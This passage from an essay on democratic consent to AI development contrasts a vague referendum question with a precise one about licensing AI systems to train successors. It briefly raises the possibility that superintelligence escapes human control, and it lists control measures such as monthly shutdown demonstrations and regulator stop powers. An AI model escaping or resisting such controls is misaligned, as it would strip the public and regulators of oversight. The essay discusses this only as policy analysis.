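A national pause also doesn't bind other countries. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower development, but he argued that companies in democracies can't slow down by more than America's lead over China. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, while China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition". If the lead is one year and voters choose a three-year pause, a Chinese company could start the transition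 before they vote again. They would still have the right to vote, but it would matter much less.

This is a reason to make a long pause conditional on other countries' behaviour, and to try hard for an agreement they can verify. It is a weaker reason to proceed. If superintelligence would probably escape human control, its danger doesn't depend much on which country builds it, and racing to be first would only bring the danger sooner.

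### One question, drafted twice

Suppose a country bars companies from letting AI systems train more capable successors unless a person approves each stage. The government wants to relax this rule and holds a referendum. Its first draft of the question reads: "Should our country embrace the AI transition, safely and for the benefit of all?"

This wording has the same faults as "Leave" and Taiwan's question about reviving the economy. It doesn't name an act, an end date or a person who would gain new powers. Voters who oppose the policy would have to vote against safety, and nobody could tell what would follow from a No.

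Now suppose that a citizens' assembly spends six months deciding what risks it would accept, and then helps to rewrite the question:

"May the AI regulator license up to three companies, from 1 January 2029 to 31 December 2030, to let AI systems train more capable AI systems without a person approving each stage, under the conditions in the Licensing Act?"

The government publishes the Act three months before the vote. The Act requires testers chosen by the regulator to examine each new system before that system may train the next one. Each company must show every month that it can shut its systems down, and the regulator can stop a project at any time. The licences end in 2030 unless voters renew them. If voters say No, the present rule stays in force.

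| Act that someone defends by citing the Yes vote | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator issues three licences for two years | Unclear | Authorized |
| A company releases the resulting systems to the public | Unclear | Not authorized |
| Ministers let AI systems decide asylum claims | Unclear | Not authorized |
| The licences continue in 2031 | Unclear | Only after another Yes |
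| Parliament gives AI systems powers that nobody can take back | Not authorized | Not authorized |

Ministers would find the first draft more useful because they could cite a Yes vote in support of almost anything. The second would give them a narrow power and a clear basis for using it. Under it, someone who voted No would still not have consented, but she would know exactly what she had lost and when she could try to win it back.

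The assembly could reconvene in 2030 to review whether the companies and the regulator had kept to the conditions, as *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* recommends. It would not replace a permanent opposition, so parties, unions and newspapers would have to watch the companies during the two years when the assembly wasn't meeting. *AI and Democratic Publics*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, criticises research on AI and democracy for concentrating on bodies chosen by lot and neglecting the lasting publics that shape how people act together.

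Even the second question implies more control than a government can guarantee. If someone steals a system trained in 2029 and copies it abroad, its effects will continue after the licences end. The official leaflet should include a warning that, although the deadline binds the companies and the regulator, the consequences may last longer. It should also include other governments' views of the plan, since their citizens would bear some of the risk without a vote.
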